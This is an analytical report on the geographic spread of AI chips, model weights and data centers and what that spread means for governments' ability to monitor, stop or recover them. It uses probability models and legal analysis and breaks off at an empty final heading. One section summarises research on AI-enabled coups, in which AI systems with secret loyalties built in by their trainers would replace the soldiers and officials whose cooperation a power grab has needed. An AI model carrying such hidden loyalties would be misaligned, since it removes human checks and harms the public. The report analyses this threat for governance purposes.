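# Dispersal of AI Compute, Chips and Model Weights Across Jurisdictions, and Its Effect on Control

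## What is being dispersed and what it means to control it

Advanced artificial intelligence depends on chips, the data centers that house and power them, the trained models that run on them, and the people who know how to build such models. All of these may be in one country, or they may be spread across several because a company builds abroad, a government licenses exports, or a country that held them has broken up. Their location matters to anyone worried about dangerous uses of AI, because a government's power to inspect a building, cut its electricity or arrest its operator mostly stops at the border.

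Suppose one country holds ten thousand AI chips and one trained model, and these assets then pass to five countries in equal shares. Each country gets two thousand chips, but because the model is a file, each also gets a working copy of it unless someone deliberately splits it into parts that are useless alone. There are still ten thousand chips, but there are now five copies of the model, five governments with a say over them, and five places from which the model could leak. No single government can now misuse all ten thousand chips or switch them all off. Which of these two changes matters more depends on what each party holds and what controlling it would involve.

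### Four assets and how they differ

An AI chip is a processor for the arithmetic of training and running large models, and "compute" usually means the capacity that such chips supply. Because chips vary widely in speed, analysts count them in H100-equivalents, after the Nvidia H100, the leading chip of 2023. *AI Chip Owners*, a public dataset from the research organization Epoch AI, divides a chip's peak number of 8-bit operations per second by the H100's and multiplies the result by the number of chips. A million of Google's TPUv7 chips, each about 2.3 times as fast as an H100, therefore count as 2.3 million H100-equivalents. The *AI Index Report 2026*, an annual survey by Stanford University's AI institute (HAI), puts the world's stock at the end of 2025 at about 17.1 million H100-equivalents.

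A trained model consists of numbers called weights. Anyone who has the weights and enough compute can run the model. The largest counts that developers have reported are about one trillion weights, though several leading companies no longer disclose their counts. At two bytes each, a trillion weights take up two terabytes, which fits on a portable drive.

The other two things being dispersed are data centers and developers. The four differ most in whether outsiders can count them, whether anyone can copy them, whether they can move, and how long they stay useful if nothing new arrives.

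| | Can a government count it? | Can someone copy it? | Can it move? | Does it work without resupply? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | Fairly well, from sales records | Only with an advanced factory | Yes, as freight | Yes, until they fail, but they lose ground to newer ones |
| Weights | No | Yes, at almost no cost | Yes, over a network | Yes, given chips to run on |
| Data centers | Yes, if large | Only by building another | No | No: they need power, cooling and spare parts |
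| Developers | Roughly | Only by teaching others | Yes, if they want to and states let them | Only while they have compute |

Much of the policy interest in chips comes from the contrast between the top two rows. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) argues that compute is the best point for governing AI because it is detectable, excludable (sellers can withhold it from particular users) and quantifiable, and because very few firms make it. Data, algorithms and trained models, by contrast, are intangible and easy to share.

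The argument is strongest for large concentrations of chips, which dispersal can break up. *The Compute Coalition*, a Carnegie Endowment paper by Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy (2026), estimates that OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, was running 100,000 Nvidia GB200 chips by December 2025, with more than 200 megawatts of computing capacity. At that ratio, 10,000 chips would need about 20 megawatts, and 2,000 would need about 4. A 200-megawatt site is hard to hide, but a 4-megawatt site is much less conspicuous among the thousands of data centers used for other purposes. Sastry and colleagues themselves recommend exempting small-scale compute from controls, for reasons of privacy and proportionality, and they concede that some dangerous specialized models may need little compute.

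Resupply is the easiest property to overlook. Epoch AI's *AI chips* estimates that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold per year since 2024. If the world's total stock grows at that rate, a holder with 1% of it who can buy no more will have 0.4% after a year and 0.16% after two. The chips will still run every model they ran before. Cutting off supply therefore makes it much harder for a holder to be among the leaders, but does very little, perhaps for years, to stop it from using the chips it already has.

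### Four tasks

"Control" covers knowing what assets exist, preventing their dangerous use, stopping a use already under way, and recovering or destroying them. A government can do one of these well and still be unable to do another.

To find out what chips exist, a government can start from manufacturers' sales, look for buildings with large power connections, and require data center operators to register. *Compute North vs. Compute South* (Lehdonvirta, Wú and Hawkins, 2024) reports that Norway has begun requiring operators to register and give the government basic details of their capacity and workloads. A government may be able to confirm that a copy of a model's weights exists, but it has no way to confirm that there are no others.

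A state can prevent access to chips by denying an export license, and a cloud company, which rents out compute over the internet, can do so by turning a customer away. Prevention works on weights only while the developer keeps the file to itself. Of 95 notable models from 2025 in Stanford HAI's count, developers offered 45 through an API, which lets customers send queries and receive answers without holding the weights. A developer who publishes an open-weight model, one whose weights anyone may download, permanently gives up this means of control.

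To stop a use of AI that is already under way, someone must be able to close the user's account or cut power to the machines in time. If ten thousand chips are all in one country, one government can order this. If they are split evenly among five countries, each government can give the order for only its own two thousand chips and must ask the other four to act on the rest. Police can recover chips by removing them from a building, and explosives can destroy them in place, but deleting a file of model weights does not remove other copies.

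Sastry and colleagues divide the subject differently, into visibility, allocation (influence over which systems get built, when and by whom) and enforcement. Visibility is the same task as knowing, and prevention and stopping fall mostly under enforcement. None of the twelve mechanisms they list, which range from an international chip registry to remote enforcement through the hardware itself, is a way of getting chips back. That omission matters little for a state with a working police force, but it matters more when the state has dissolved or when the host of a foreign-owned facility turns hostile.

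### Dispersal without proliferation, and the reverse

Dispersal is the spread of AI developers, chips or weights across several jurisdictions, whether or not their total grows. Proliferation is a rise in the number of actors who can use a capability without anyone else's consent. Either can happen without the other, but they often happen together, as when five governments each end up with two thousand chips and a working model.

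Amazon, Microsoft and Google each run data centers in many countries outside the United States, according to *US Rises Again as Synergy Updates Its Ranking* (2026), from the market research firm Synergy Research Group. When one of these companies opens a site in a new country but still decides who may log in, compute has dispersed, but nobody new can use it without the company's permission. That depends on the host government leaving the site alone. A government that seized the building would have custody (physical possession), but it would add to proliferation only if it also had use control (the ability to make the machines work).

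xAI, the company that makes the Grok models, is an example of the reverse case. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the compute they use, so the cloud companies that own it could in principle cut them off. Epoch AI notes that xAI, before SpaceX acquired it, was the only major specialist developer that owned most of its compute. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) reports that in March 2025 xAI's Colossus cluster had about $7 billion worth of hardware and drew an estimated 300 megawatts. Once Colossus was running, one more company could train a large model without a cloud company's consent, even though no chips had left the United States.

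### Who owns the compute, and where it stands

Ownership of AI compute is heavily concentrated. Epoch AI estimates that five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) held 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. These "hyperscalers" build data centers on the largest scale. Google alone has the equivalent of about five million H100s, roughly a quarter of the world total, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026). Chinese companies together own just over 5%.

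The most commonly cited figure for location is that the United States hosts about three quarters of large AI clusters. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* put the American share of performance at around 75% in March 2025 and China's at around 15%. Its dataset held 850,000 H100-equivalents in the United States, 110,000 in China and 50,000 in the European Union, and covered only 10 to 20% of the world's capacity. Phillips-Robins and colleagues give almost three quarters for May 2025, as does Epoch AI from its own cluster data, so these may well be the same estimate. Epoch AI has since retired that dataset.

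A different method provides a better check. In October 2026, Epoch AI used customs records and domestic production data to estimate that 72% of the AI compute shipped since 2022 had ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including the chips that China makes itself (*Geopolitics of AI*). The earlier estimate relies on what owners publish about their clusters, so the two methods have different blind spots, but their figures for the American share are within a few percentage points of each other.

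China's share is much less certain. Staff at the Federal Reserve (2026) treat the Chinese cluster figures as a lower bound, because they include only verified systems in an opaque market. The comparison also depends on the unit. The American clusters in the 2025 dataset have 4.8 times the performance of the Chinese ones in 16-bit arithmetic, but 7.7 times in H100-equivalents. The conversion to H100-equivalents divides by the H100's 8-bit speed, so chips with no 8-bit mode count for less, and China's clusters presumably contain more of them.

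Synergy Research Group's *Hyperscale Data Center Count Hits 1,136* puts the American share of hyperscale data center capacity at 54% at the end of 2024. This is much lower than the other estimates but does not contradict them, because it measures something else. Synergy counts megawatts of power for computing equipment across 19 large internet companies and for every kind of work, including search, social media, online shopping and games as well as AI. A megawatt of old storage servers counts the same as a megawatt of new AI chips. Ordinary cloud services also need to be near their customers to avoid delays, whereas developers can easily run training jobs on another continent. AI clusters should therefore be more geographically concentrated than data centers in general, and the trend is consistent with this. The American share rose from 52% to 55% in the three years to the third quarter of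 2025, and Synergy Research Group's *Hyperscale Spending Spree is Driving Dramatic Growth in Data Center Capacity* (2025) attributes the rise to AI.

Data center counts are the least useful measure. Stanford HAI warns that they do not reflect the facilities' size, computing capacity or use. The United States has 5,427 data centers, Germany 529, the United Kingdom 523 and China 449, but Germany's higher count does not mean it is ahead of China in AI.

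The share of AI compute that five American firms own (71%) is close to the share located in the United States (72 to 75%), but this is partly chance. The two shares overlap, but some of the five firms' chips are in other countries, and some of the chips in the United States belong to other firms, such as xAI. China's share is 5% by ownership but 10% by location. Smuggling may explain part of that gap, because the ownership estimate excludes smuggled chips. Epoch AI's median estimate of chips smuggled into China through 2025 is 660,000 H100-equivalents, with a range from 290,000 to 1.6 million. The median would add between three and four percentage points to China's ownership share. The ownership estimate also excludes the compute that Chinese companies rent abroad.

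Whether the owner or the location of compute matters more depends on what a government wants to do. The owner can stop a training run immediately by closing the account, but a government that wants to seize the machines needs the cooperation of the state that hosts them.

Manufacturing is even more concentrated. The Taiwanese company TSMC fabricates virtually every leading AI chip, including Nvidia's and AMD's. Its expansion in the United States began operating in 2025. Three firms, two South Korean and one American, lead in making the high-bandwidth memory that the chips need, and the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the lithography machines used to produce the most advanced chips. Chips may therefore disperse widely even though only a few places can make replacements.

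### Compute North, Compute South

To study where customers could rent AI chips, Lehdonvirta and colleagues listed every "cloud region" offered by six large providers (Amazon, Microsoft, Google, Alibaba, Huawei and Tencent) in October 2023. A cloud region is a cluster of linked data centers that customers can select by location. The researchers recorded which Nvidia chips were available to rent in each of the 187 regions. They also interviewed ten people from cloud companies, policy and research.

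Only 39 countries had a region, and 30 had one with AI chips. China and the United States together hosted 49 of the 101 regions with such chips. China had 27 and the United States 22, but China's mostly had the V100, a chip from 2017. The H100, then the newest, was available only in eight American regions and one Dutch region.

The study uses this to sort countries into three groups. The "Compute North" consists of 15 countries, besides the two giants, that host chips good enough to train advanced models (the A100 of 2020 or the H100). The "Compute South" is 13 countries with nothing better than the V100, which can run finished models but is slow for training. All other countries form the "Compute Desert". The grouping matters for control because a state can most easily enforce its rules on equipment inside its own territory. A Compute North government could demand an audit before a training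 run starts on its soil. A Compute South government can decide which models run locally, but has little influence over how they are made. A Compute Desert government can do neither, although a rich one may be able to buy the computing power it lacks.

The census counts cloud regions, not chips, so a site with fifty processors counts the same as one with fifty thousand. It omits private clusters and Google's own TPU chips, which Epoch AI now puts at almost four million H100-equivalents, about a fifth of the world total. It is also three years old. The United Arab Emirates had three cloud regions in 2023 and no AI chips in any of them, and developers have since planned a one-gigawatt AI cluster in Abu Dhabi. Malaysia had a single region with V100s, and Synergy now lists its state of Johor among the fastest-growing hyperscale markets. Individual countries have surely changed groups, but the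 United States still has a large lead in training hardware.

Lehdonvirta and colleagues also acknowledge that they did not consider the nationality of the providers, whose home governments may claim authority over facilities abroad. All six providers in the census are American or Chinese, so the cloud regions that placed each of the 28 countries in the Compute North or Compute South belonged to companies that also answer to the US or Chinese government.

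## How independent and joint holders change the risk

When an American company runs a data center abroad, both the company and the host government have some power over it. If either could run the machines without the other, there would be two parties who might misuse them. If the machines work only when both cooperate, misuse would require both to go along with it.

Independent holders can each use a capability alone, such as five governments that each have a full copy of a model's weights and the chips to run it. Joint holders each have a necessary part of the capability, so none can use it alone. Adding independent holders raises the risk of misuse, while adding joint holders lowers it. The size of both effects can be calculated with elementary probability.

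### The arithmetic

Suppose each holder has the same chance, p, of misusing the capability over some period, and the holders decide independently. Each refrains with probability 1 − p, so all n refrain with probability (1 − p)^n. The chance that at least one of n independent holders misuses the capability is therefore 1 − (1 − p)^n. Joint holders can misuse it only if they all agree to, which has probability p^n.

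If p is 10%, an illustrative figure and not an estimate, the risk is 27.1% (1 − 0.9³) with three independent holders and 0.1% (0.1³) with three joint holders. The holders' intentions are the same in both cases.

Some arrangements fall in between, such as a lock that opens with any two of three keys. Misuse then happens if exactly two holders want it or all three do, which has probability 3p²(1 − p) + p³, or 2.8%.

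The two formulas swap when the holders need to stop a use. Let q be the chance that a holder stops when there is good reason to. If the holders are independent, the use ends only when all of them stop, which has probability q^n. If they hold jointly, any one of them can end it, so the probability is 1 − (1 − q)^n. But any joint holder can also block a beneficial use. The table uses 10% for p, 80% for q, and 90% for the chance that a holder agrees to a beneficial use.

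| | Someone misuses it | Use stops when it should | A beneficial use goes ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| One holder | 10% | 80% | 90% |
| Three independent holders | 27.1% | 51.2% | 99.9% |
| Any two of three | 2.8% | 89.6% | 97.2% |
| Three joint holders | 0.1% | 99.2% | 72.9% |

The two-of-three rule has a lower risk of misuse than a single holder in every column, but only because each holder is more likely to decide well than badly. If each were 60% likely to favor misuse, the rule would raise the risk from 60% to 64.8%.

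Risk also accumulates over time, which matters especially for weights because they do not wear out. If each holder carries a 1% risk per year, the cumulative risk after ten years is 9.6% with one holder and 26% with three independent holders.

### Chips divide and weights do not

These formulas give the chance that somebody misuses a capability, but not how much of it they misuse. In the earlier example, ten thousand chips pass from one country to five. While one country holds them all, there is a 10% chance that it misuses all ten thousand. After the split, there is a 41% chance that at least one country misuses its two thousand, but only a 1 in 100,000 chance that all five do. The expected number of misused chips is one thousand in both cases, so if harm were strictly proportional to the number of chips misused, the split would not change the average harm. It would make small misuses more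 common and the largest ones very rare.

With the model's weights, of which each country has a whole copy, the expected number of misused copies goes up from 0.1 to 0.5.

A dangerous use probably needs some minimum number of chips, and the risk depends heavily on that number. If 1,500 chips are enough, each of the five countries can act alone and the risk is 41%. If the use takes 5,000, three countries have to pool their chips and the risk is 0.86%. So the same countries can be independent holders for one use and joint holders for another. When developers find ways to do the same work with fewer chips, joint holders can become independent holders without getting any more chips.

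### Holders who err together, and holders who differ

Real holders do not decide independently, because they read the same intelligence, fear the same enemies and may ask the same AI models for advice. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) cites an evaluation of more than 350 language models in which, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. Copies of a single model are even more alike. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) describes a hypothetical case in which five fraud-detection agents built on one base model all miss a new kind of fraud because the base model misreads it.

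We can model this crudely by supposing that the three holders act as one with probability c and independently otherwise. With c at 10%, the risk from three independent holders falls only from 27.1% to 25.4%, but the risk from three joint holders rises from 0.1% to about 1.1%. With c at 50%, the joint risk is 5%. Most of the apparent safety of joint holding therefore depends on the holders judging separately, which two governments in a close alliance may not do.

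Holders also differ in how dangerous they are. Suppose two have a 1% chance of misuse and the third has 28%, so the average is still 10%. If they are independent, the risk is 29.4%, nearly all of it from the third holder. If they are joint, the risk is about one in 36,000, because the two cautious holders would also have to agree. *Learning and Communication Towards Unanimous Consent* (2024), a work of economic theory, reaches the corresponding result for persuasion. Someone who needs every party's consent has to convince only the most reluctant one, since whatever satisfies that party satisfies the others.

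However strongly the holders' decisions are correlated, the risk from independent holders is at least that of the most dangerous one alone, and the risk from joint holders is at most that of the least dangerous one alone. Extra independent holders can therefore make the world safer only if their presence lowers p, the chance that each holder misuses the capability, or reduces the harm a misuse does.

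### Misuse without bad intentions

*The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) shows that the same arithmetic applies to people who all want the best for everyone, so p need not be the chance that a holder is malicious. In the paper's model, each of N agents can take some step alone, such as publishing a dangerous discovery. The step has a true value V, which nobody knows. Each agent estimates V with a random error and acts if the estimate is positive. When V is negative, the step should not happen, but it happens if even one agent overestimates V by enough.

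If the errors are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, and V is −1, each agent has a 16% chance of wrongly going ahead. The chance that at least one does so is 40% with three agents, 50% with four and 58% with five. This effect, called the unilateralist's curse, resembles the winner's curse at auctions, where the highest bidder tends to be the one who most overestimated the item's value.

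Bostrom and colleagues cite Thomas Austin, who released a dozen or two rabbits in Australia in 1859. Many other people could have done so but had not, and the rabbits went on to destroy large areas of farmland. Releasing open-weight models carries the same kind of risk. If several developers have models of similar ability, the one most in favor of publishing decides for all of them, and none can reverse the decision.

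One remedy for the curse is a majority vote among those able to act. In the model, this does nearly as well as perfect knowledge would, since it follows the median estimate rather than the most optimistic one. Agents who cannot communicate can each require a higher estimate of the action's value before acting. Under certain assumptions about which values are likely, the best threshold is 0.54 for two agents and 1 for four, instead of zero. The blog post *Rational unilateralists aren't so cursed* stresses this point in response to readers who assume that the curse affects even agents who adjust for it.

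Dispersal across borders makes both remedies harder to apply. To choose the right threshold, a holder has to know roughly how many other holders there are, but nobody can count the copies of a model. Obeying the law would normally settle the matter within one country, but not between countries. Bostrom and colleagues point out that deference to national laws creates a new unilateralist situation, in which the nation with the most favorable estimate of a step's value is the most likely to allow it. A vote among the holders would be biased toward countries that favored the capability, because those that judged it too dangerous to build would have no vote.

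*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* objects that people who acted without general consent have done a great deal of good. Bostrom and colleagues had already raised this difficulty with the example of Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers on the Vietnam War although most of his cleared colleagues presumably would not have. They reply that successes may be remembered better than failures, and that past societies may have been so deferential that some extra unilateral action did them good. The objection is fair for reversible steps with limited effects, but much weaker for the misuse of a capability that could kill very many people, where one failure could outweigh many successes.

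### The price of a veto

Bostrom and colleagues also use the term "unilateralist's curse" for the opposite case, in which a plan needs everyone's participation. The most pessimistic agent then decides whether the plan goes ahead, so good plans fail too often. Their example is the United Nations Security Council, where any of the five permanent members can veto a non-procedural resolution.

Property lawyers and economists call this problem the anticommons. *The Tragedy of the Anticommons*, by Michael Heller, describes a resource with too many owners, each of whom can block the others, so that nobody can use it if they fail to cooperate. *Symmetric Tragedies* (Buchanan and Yoon, 2000) treats this as the mirror image of a commons, in which many people have the right to use a resource and they overuse it. It traces the underuse in an anticommons to multiple rights to exclude.

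This can happen even when no owner is hostile. Suppose that demand for a data center falls in a straight line as the price rises, from full use when it is free to none at some maximum price. A single owner who wants the most income will charge half the maximum and fill half the center. Now suppose that three parties each have the right to exclude users, and each sets its own fee. Each ignores the income that the other two lose when its fee drives customers away. Together they charge three quarters of the maximum and fill a quarter of the center. Their combined income is a quarter less than the single owner's, so they would all do better to agree on one price.

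Joint holding is meant to cause this kind of underuse when the use is dangerous. But the underuse is itself dangerous when the blocked use is defensive, for instance when joint holders need a model quickly to find the flaw that an attacker is exploiting. In the table, three joint holders fail to approve a beneficial use 27.1% of the time, and five would fail 41% of the time. The probabilities multiply in the same way when several new states each inherit part of a chip supply chain, because every part must work before anyone gets a chip.

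### How care changes with the number of holders

So far we have assumed that each holder is as careful when there are other holders as it would be alone. There are good reasons to doubt this, and they differ for independent and joint holders.

The economist Jack Hirshleifer (1983), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, distinguished several ways individual efforts can combine into a shared benefit. Under the weakest-link rule, the smallest contribution sets the benefit for the whole group, as when a flood enters an island at the lowest point of its dike. Under the best-shot rule, the largest contribution sets it and the others add nothing.

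If every holder has a full copy of the weights, protecting them from theft is a weakest-link problem. A thief needs only one copy, so four excellent security teams do not make up for a poor fifth. If the holders instead split the keys to the weights so that a thief must steal every part, protection is closer to best-shot, because one well-guarded part is enough to defeat the theft.

Harrison and Hirshleifer, in *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest-Link/Best-Shot Models of Public Goods*, tested the prediction that people free ride, or leave the effort to others, least under the weakest-link rule and most under the best-shot rule. Their experiments strongly confirmed it. Under weakest-link, a participant whose neglect ruins the result for everyone, including himself, has a reason to do his part. This is somewhat reassuring about independent holders, provided that they all want to prevent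 theft. The experiments gave their subjects a shared goal by design, but a hostile government might not share the goal of preventing theft. The result is a warning about joint holders, since each may relax in the belief that another is keeping watch.

Scott Sagan's *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004) made a similar argument about nuclear security. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, many experts wanted more guards at American nuclear facilities. Sagan gave three reasons why extra guards might reduce security. A guard may be working for the attackers, and one such insider can disable the whole force (a common-mode error). Guards may shirk because they count on their colleagues. Managers who feel safer may take greater risks, which Sagan called overcompensation.

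Bunn (2004), in *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, restates the numbers behind the shirking argument. A lone guard is 75% effective, and each additional guard lowers every guard's effectiveness by 15 percentage points. If one effective guard is enough to stop an attack, two guards give 84% security, three give 83%, five give 56%, and six give 0%.

Bunn's main criticism is that the conclusion depends on how strong the shirking is, which nobody has measured. If each extra guard instead multiplies everyone's effectiveness by 0.85, security rises to about 92% with five guards and then declines slowly, never reaching zero. With a multiplier of 0.95, it rises to nearly 100% and stays there for any plausible number of guards. Bunn considers the multiplying versions more plausible because many facilities employ large guard forces. Ghaffarzadegan (2008), in *How a System Backfires*,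 simulated a generic security system with Sagan's three effects. Common-mode error made the system backfire and shirking made that worse, but overcompensation did not make it backfire.

In Sagan's insider problem, guards who can each open the vault alone are independent holders. If each of n guards has probability p of being a traitor, the chance that at least one is a traitor is 1 − (1 − p)^n, which grows with n. Bunn notes that a larger force also makes the remedy possible, because it has enough people for a two-man rule, under which nobody is ever alone with the material. This rule makes the guards joint holders. Those who handle nuclear weapons routinely follow such a rule, and Russia's weapons guards use a three-person version.

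Shirking would have to be severe to undo that gain. If three joint holders still decide separately, they are safer than one holder with a 10% chance of misuse as long as each is less than 46% likely to go along with misuse. Correlation between their decisions is a more serious threat than shirking, as it was in Ghaffarzadegan's simulation.

### Races between developers

Competition gives independent holders another reason to be careless. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, model n teams racing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability drawn at random between 0 and μ and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so the team with the highest capability minus safety wins. Its AI works as intended with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. A working AI is worth 1 to the team that built it and 1 − e to each of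 the others, where e measures enmity between teams, while a disaster is worth 0 to everyone.

Suppose that no team knows any team's capability, including its own. If a team cuts its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ, and winning instead of losing is worth s × e. But the team already wins 1/n of the time, and in those cases the cut adds ε to the risk of disaster. Gains and losses balance at s = μ/(en), where no team can do better by changing its own safety alone. If μ is larger than en, all teams choose full safety. With e and μ both equal to 1, two teams face a 50% risk of disaster and five teams face 80%.

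Lower enmity reduces the risk considerably. At e = 0.5, the two-team risk falls to zero and the five-team risk to 60%. More information, surprisingly, raises the risk. With e and μ both at 1, two teams face a risk of 67% if they know their own capabilities, or one another's, instead of 50%. This result matters for governments that hope to calm a race by revealing how far each side has got. It applies only to knowledge of progress, because the model doesn't include inspectors who verify safety precautions.

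Extra teams can reduce the danger when each team knows only its own capability, because the weaker teams are then the ones that take risks, and with more teams in the race the winner is less likely to be weak. This matters only if capability counts for much more than risk-taking. With e at 0.5 and μ at 6, the risk of disaster is 0.5% for five teams and 2.1% for two. With μ at 1, it is 72% for five teams and 56% for two.

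When the model is applied to dispersal, each developer counts as one team, even a company that opens data centers in ten countries. The number of teams rises when a country that used to rent compute starts its own program, or when a state breaks up and two successors each continue its work. The model also leaves out deliberate misuse. It includes only accidents, which every team wants to avoid, so a team with no rivals would choose full safety. People who want AI to be dispersed are often worried about such a team, which the model treats as safe.

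### When the single holder is the danger

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that advanced AI could let a very small group take over a state. People who seize or abuse power have always needed the cooperation of others, such as soldiers and civil servants, who could refuse. AI systems able to do the same work would remove that need. The systems might be openly loyal to a head of state or the head of a company, or have secret loyalties built in by whoever trained them. A small group might also have exclusive access to the most capable systems.

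In the terms used here, soldiers and officials are joint holders of a state's power. If a coup needs ten officers, and each decides separately with a 50% chance of going along, the chance that all ten do is about one in a thousand. The true chance is higher because officers watch one another closely. If the leader can replace all ten with AI, the coup depends only on the leader's willingness. Keeping AI in a single place would then remove the check that has made such a takeover difficult.

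The table's figures for a single holder are also too favorable in this case. The 80% chance that use stops when it should applies only if someone, such as a court or a regulator, can force the holder to stop. If the holder controls the courts and the police, nobody can, and use stops only if the holder decides to stop. Misuse by a sole holder may also be far larger in scale, because no one else has the means to resist it. If there were other holders, they could expose the plan, defend themselves against it or retaliate, and a leader who expected this would have less reason to try.

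Three independent holders are safer than one holder with a 10% risk if the presence of rivals brings each holder's own risk below about 3.5%. Rivals could do this by deterring attempts or by defeating them. Suppose each holder still has a 10% chance of making an attempt, but each of its two rivals has an independent chance r of foiling it. If r is 50%, an attempt survives both rivals a quarter of the time, and the chance that any of the three holders succeeds is about 7%, below the single holder's 10%. If r is only 10%, the risk rises to 22%. The three holders together are as risky as the single holder when r is about 41%.

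The risk then depends on whether a rival's copy of the capability helps with defense, and whether that defense comes soon enough. In computer security a copy may often help, because a second holder can use it to search its own software for the flaws an attacker would exploit, though repairs take time to reach every machine. The case is much worse for a model that helps design a pathogen. Another holder's copy might speed up work on a vaccine, but people would fall ill before the vaccine was ready, and each extra copy would add another way for a pathogen to be released.

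Giving a second party a veto, through control of a key or a necessary component, also addresses the concern about a single holder without making more copies. Neither party can then act alone. This works only while the first holder cannot seize or rebuild the missing part. A government with the machines on its own soil and enough skilled engineers might be able to do that, which would make it a sole holder again.

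## Who has authority over a data center abroad

A data center in Malaysia might have a Malaysian landlord, an American operator, American-designed chips made in Taiwan and a Chinese customer. Several governments could claim some authority over it. The legal basis for such a claim is called a jurisdictional hook. The main hooks for a data center are its location, its operator's nationality, its owner's nationality and the export law that applies to its chips.

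Richardson, Yi and colleagues (2025) point out in *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* that a government can claim authority over a data center without controlling it. Whether it can compel access to data or restrict the use of compute depends on its power to enforce orders, the company's cooperation and agreements with other states. Each legal basis for a claim therefore makes a government depend on different people.

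### Territory

International law lets a state regulate conduct on its own territory, as well as conduct elsewhere that has substantial effects there. The state hosting a data center can act without help from abroad. It can require registration, inspect the building, demand records and order a shutdown. If the operator refuses, police can enter the site, or the power company can disconnect it.

The host government needs help to shut down only part of a data center. Officials can measure how much electricity the site draws, but they cannot tell from this what each customer is running. If they want to stop one dangerous training run in a building that also stores hospital records, they depend on the operator's engineers, who know which machines to turn off and may be in another country. Without those engineers, the host may have to cut off every customer or none. A shutdown order also applies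 only within the host's borders, so a customer who keeps a copy of its work elsewhere can start again there.

### The operator's nationality

A state can also regulate its own nationals abroad, including companies. An operator's home government can order it to keep records, verify its customers' identities, or close an account. Several countries, including the United States and China, have laws that require their companies to hand over data wherever they store it.

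The home government can act more precisely than the host, because a cloud company can close one customer's account from its headquarters and leave everyone else's running. However, the home government must rely on the company to obey and on the host to let it. The host could forbid the company's local subsidiary to carry out a foreign order, and the subsidiary's staff would then have to break one country's law or the other's. Richardson and colleagues expect that the United States would have to negotiate such claims of authority with host countries, as it did after the CLOUD Act, a 2018 law on data that American companies hold abroad. The home government also loses its authority if the operator sells the site or the customer moves to a company from another country.

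As long as a data center abroad needs both the host country's permission and the operator's cooperation, the host government and the operator's home government share authority over it, and either can stop a dangerous use.

### 775 projects outside the United States

Richardson and colleagues compiled a dataset of 775 data center projects in 123 countries outside the United States to estimate how often the second hook is available. They used an AI search tool to look for projects in each of 193 countries, drew entries from the news articles, government announcements and industry reports they found, and reviewed every entry by hand. Data collection ended in the third quarter of 2024. The projects, both existing and planned, represent $360 billion of investment.

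The researchers counted a company as the operator if it ran the site or provided cloud services there, but not if it supplied only money or hardware. Few projects disclose how many chips they have, so the researchers used investment as a rough measure of computing capacity.

| Operator | Share of projects | Share of investment | Share of AI projects | Share of AI investment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
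| American | 18% | 48% | 27% | 56% |
| Chinese | 8% | 5% | 6% | 0% |
| Domestic (except Chinese) | 10% | 11% | 16% | 19% |
| Other foreign | 12% | 0% | 1% | 0% |
| None identified | 53% | 36% | 48% | 25% |

American companies operate fewer than one in five of the projects, but those projects account for almost half of the investment, so their sites must be much larger than average. In 26 countries, the only American or Chinese operators identified were American, and in eight they were Chinese. Only five countries had both: Chile, Kenya, Namibia, Norway and Saudi Arabia.

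Richardson and colleagues combine the 48% with Synergy Research Group's estimate that 54% of capacity is inside the United States. If American companies operate 48% of the other 46%, the US government has some authority over about 76% of the world's compute (0.54 + 0.46 × 0.48). Replacing 48% with the AI figure of 56% raises the total to 80%.

These totals are very rough. The largest gap is the 36% of investment with no identified operator. If American companies run all of it, the 76% would rise to 93%. Synergy's figure also covers every kind of computing at large internet companies. Epoch AI's estimate that 72% of AI compute is in the United States is a better starting point for AI, and gives a total of about 88%. But this assumes American companies operate 56% of everything elsewhere, including China's roughly 10% of AI compute. If they operate none of China's share, the total is about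 82%.

The sample may be unrepresentative too. The researchers' standard search question was about "sovereign compute projects", which probably favored government-backed projects, and they warn that information on China is especially scarce. They also put the foreign-operated share of investment at about 53%, but this includes sites that Chinese companies run inside China. Chinese companies' sites elsewhere account for only 1%, so the foreign share should be about 49%. These problems don't overturn the main finding that a government can host an expensive data center and still share authority over it with the US government.

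### The owner's nationality

A data center's owner and operator can be different companies. An investment fund may own the building, a leasing company may own the chips, and a third company may manage the machines. The owner's government can tax or prohibit the investment, require the owner to report it, or order a sale.

To affect what happens inside the data center, that government must work through the owner's contractual rights. A landlord can end a lease and a majority shareholder can replace the directors, but neither can necessarily log in to the machines. These steps are slow, and if the tenant or the directors resist, the owner has to ask the host country's courts to enforce its rights. If the government orders the owner to sell, it may have no authority over the buyer, which can defeat the purpose of the order.

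American companies had a role as operator, owner, funder or hardware supplier in projects that made up 68% of the investment in Richardson and colleagues' dataset. For AI projects, the figure was 93%. In a substantial part of the market, then, American companies are involved but don't run the machines, which gives the US government less control than it would have if they did.

### Export law that follows the chip

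American export law covers shipments from the United States, later shipments between foreign countries, and transfers within a foreign country. It also covers some goods that have never been in the United States, if their makers used American technology. Washington uses this provision, the foreign direct product rule, to claim authority over advanced chips from Taiwanese factories. Richardson and colleagues found American-designed processors in every AI project whose processors they could identify, so the claim reaches very widely.

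The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which administers export controls within the US Commerce Department, can require a license before a sale and attach conditions to how the buyer uses the chips. It must rely on the seller to ask the right questions and on the buyer to answer honestly, and the controls also fail if smugglers move the chips on. Even when BIS discovers a violation, it cannot switch off chips abroad. It can prosecute anyone within reach of American courts and refuse to license more chips. The threat of refusal works only on buyers who want more American chips and cannot get equally good ones elsewhere.

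### Renting chips that a company could not buy

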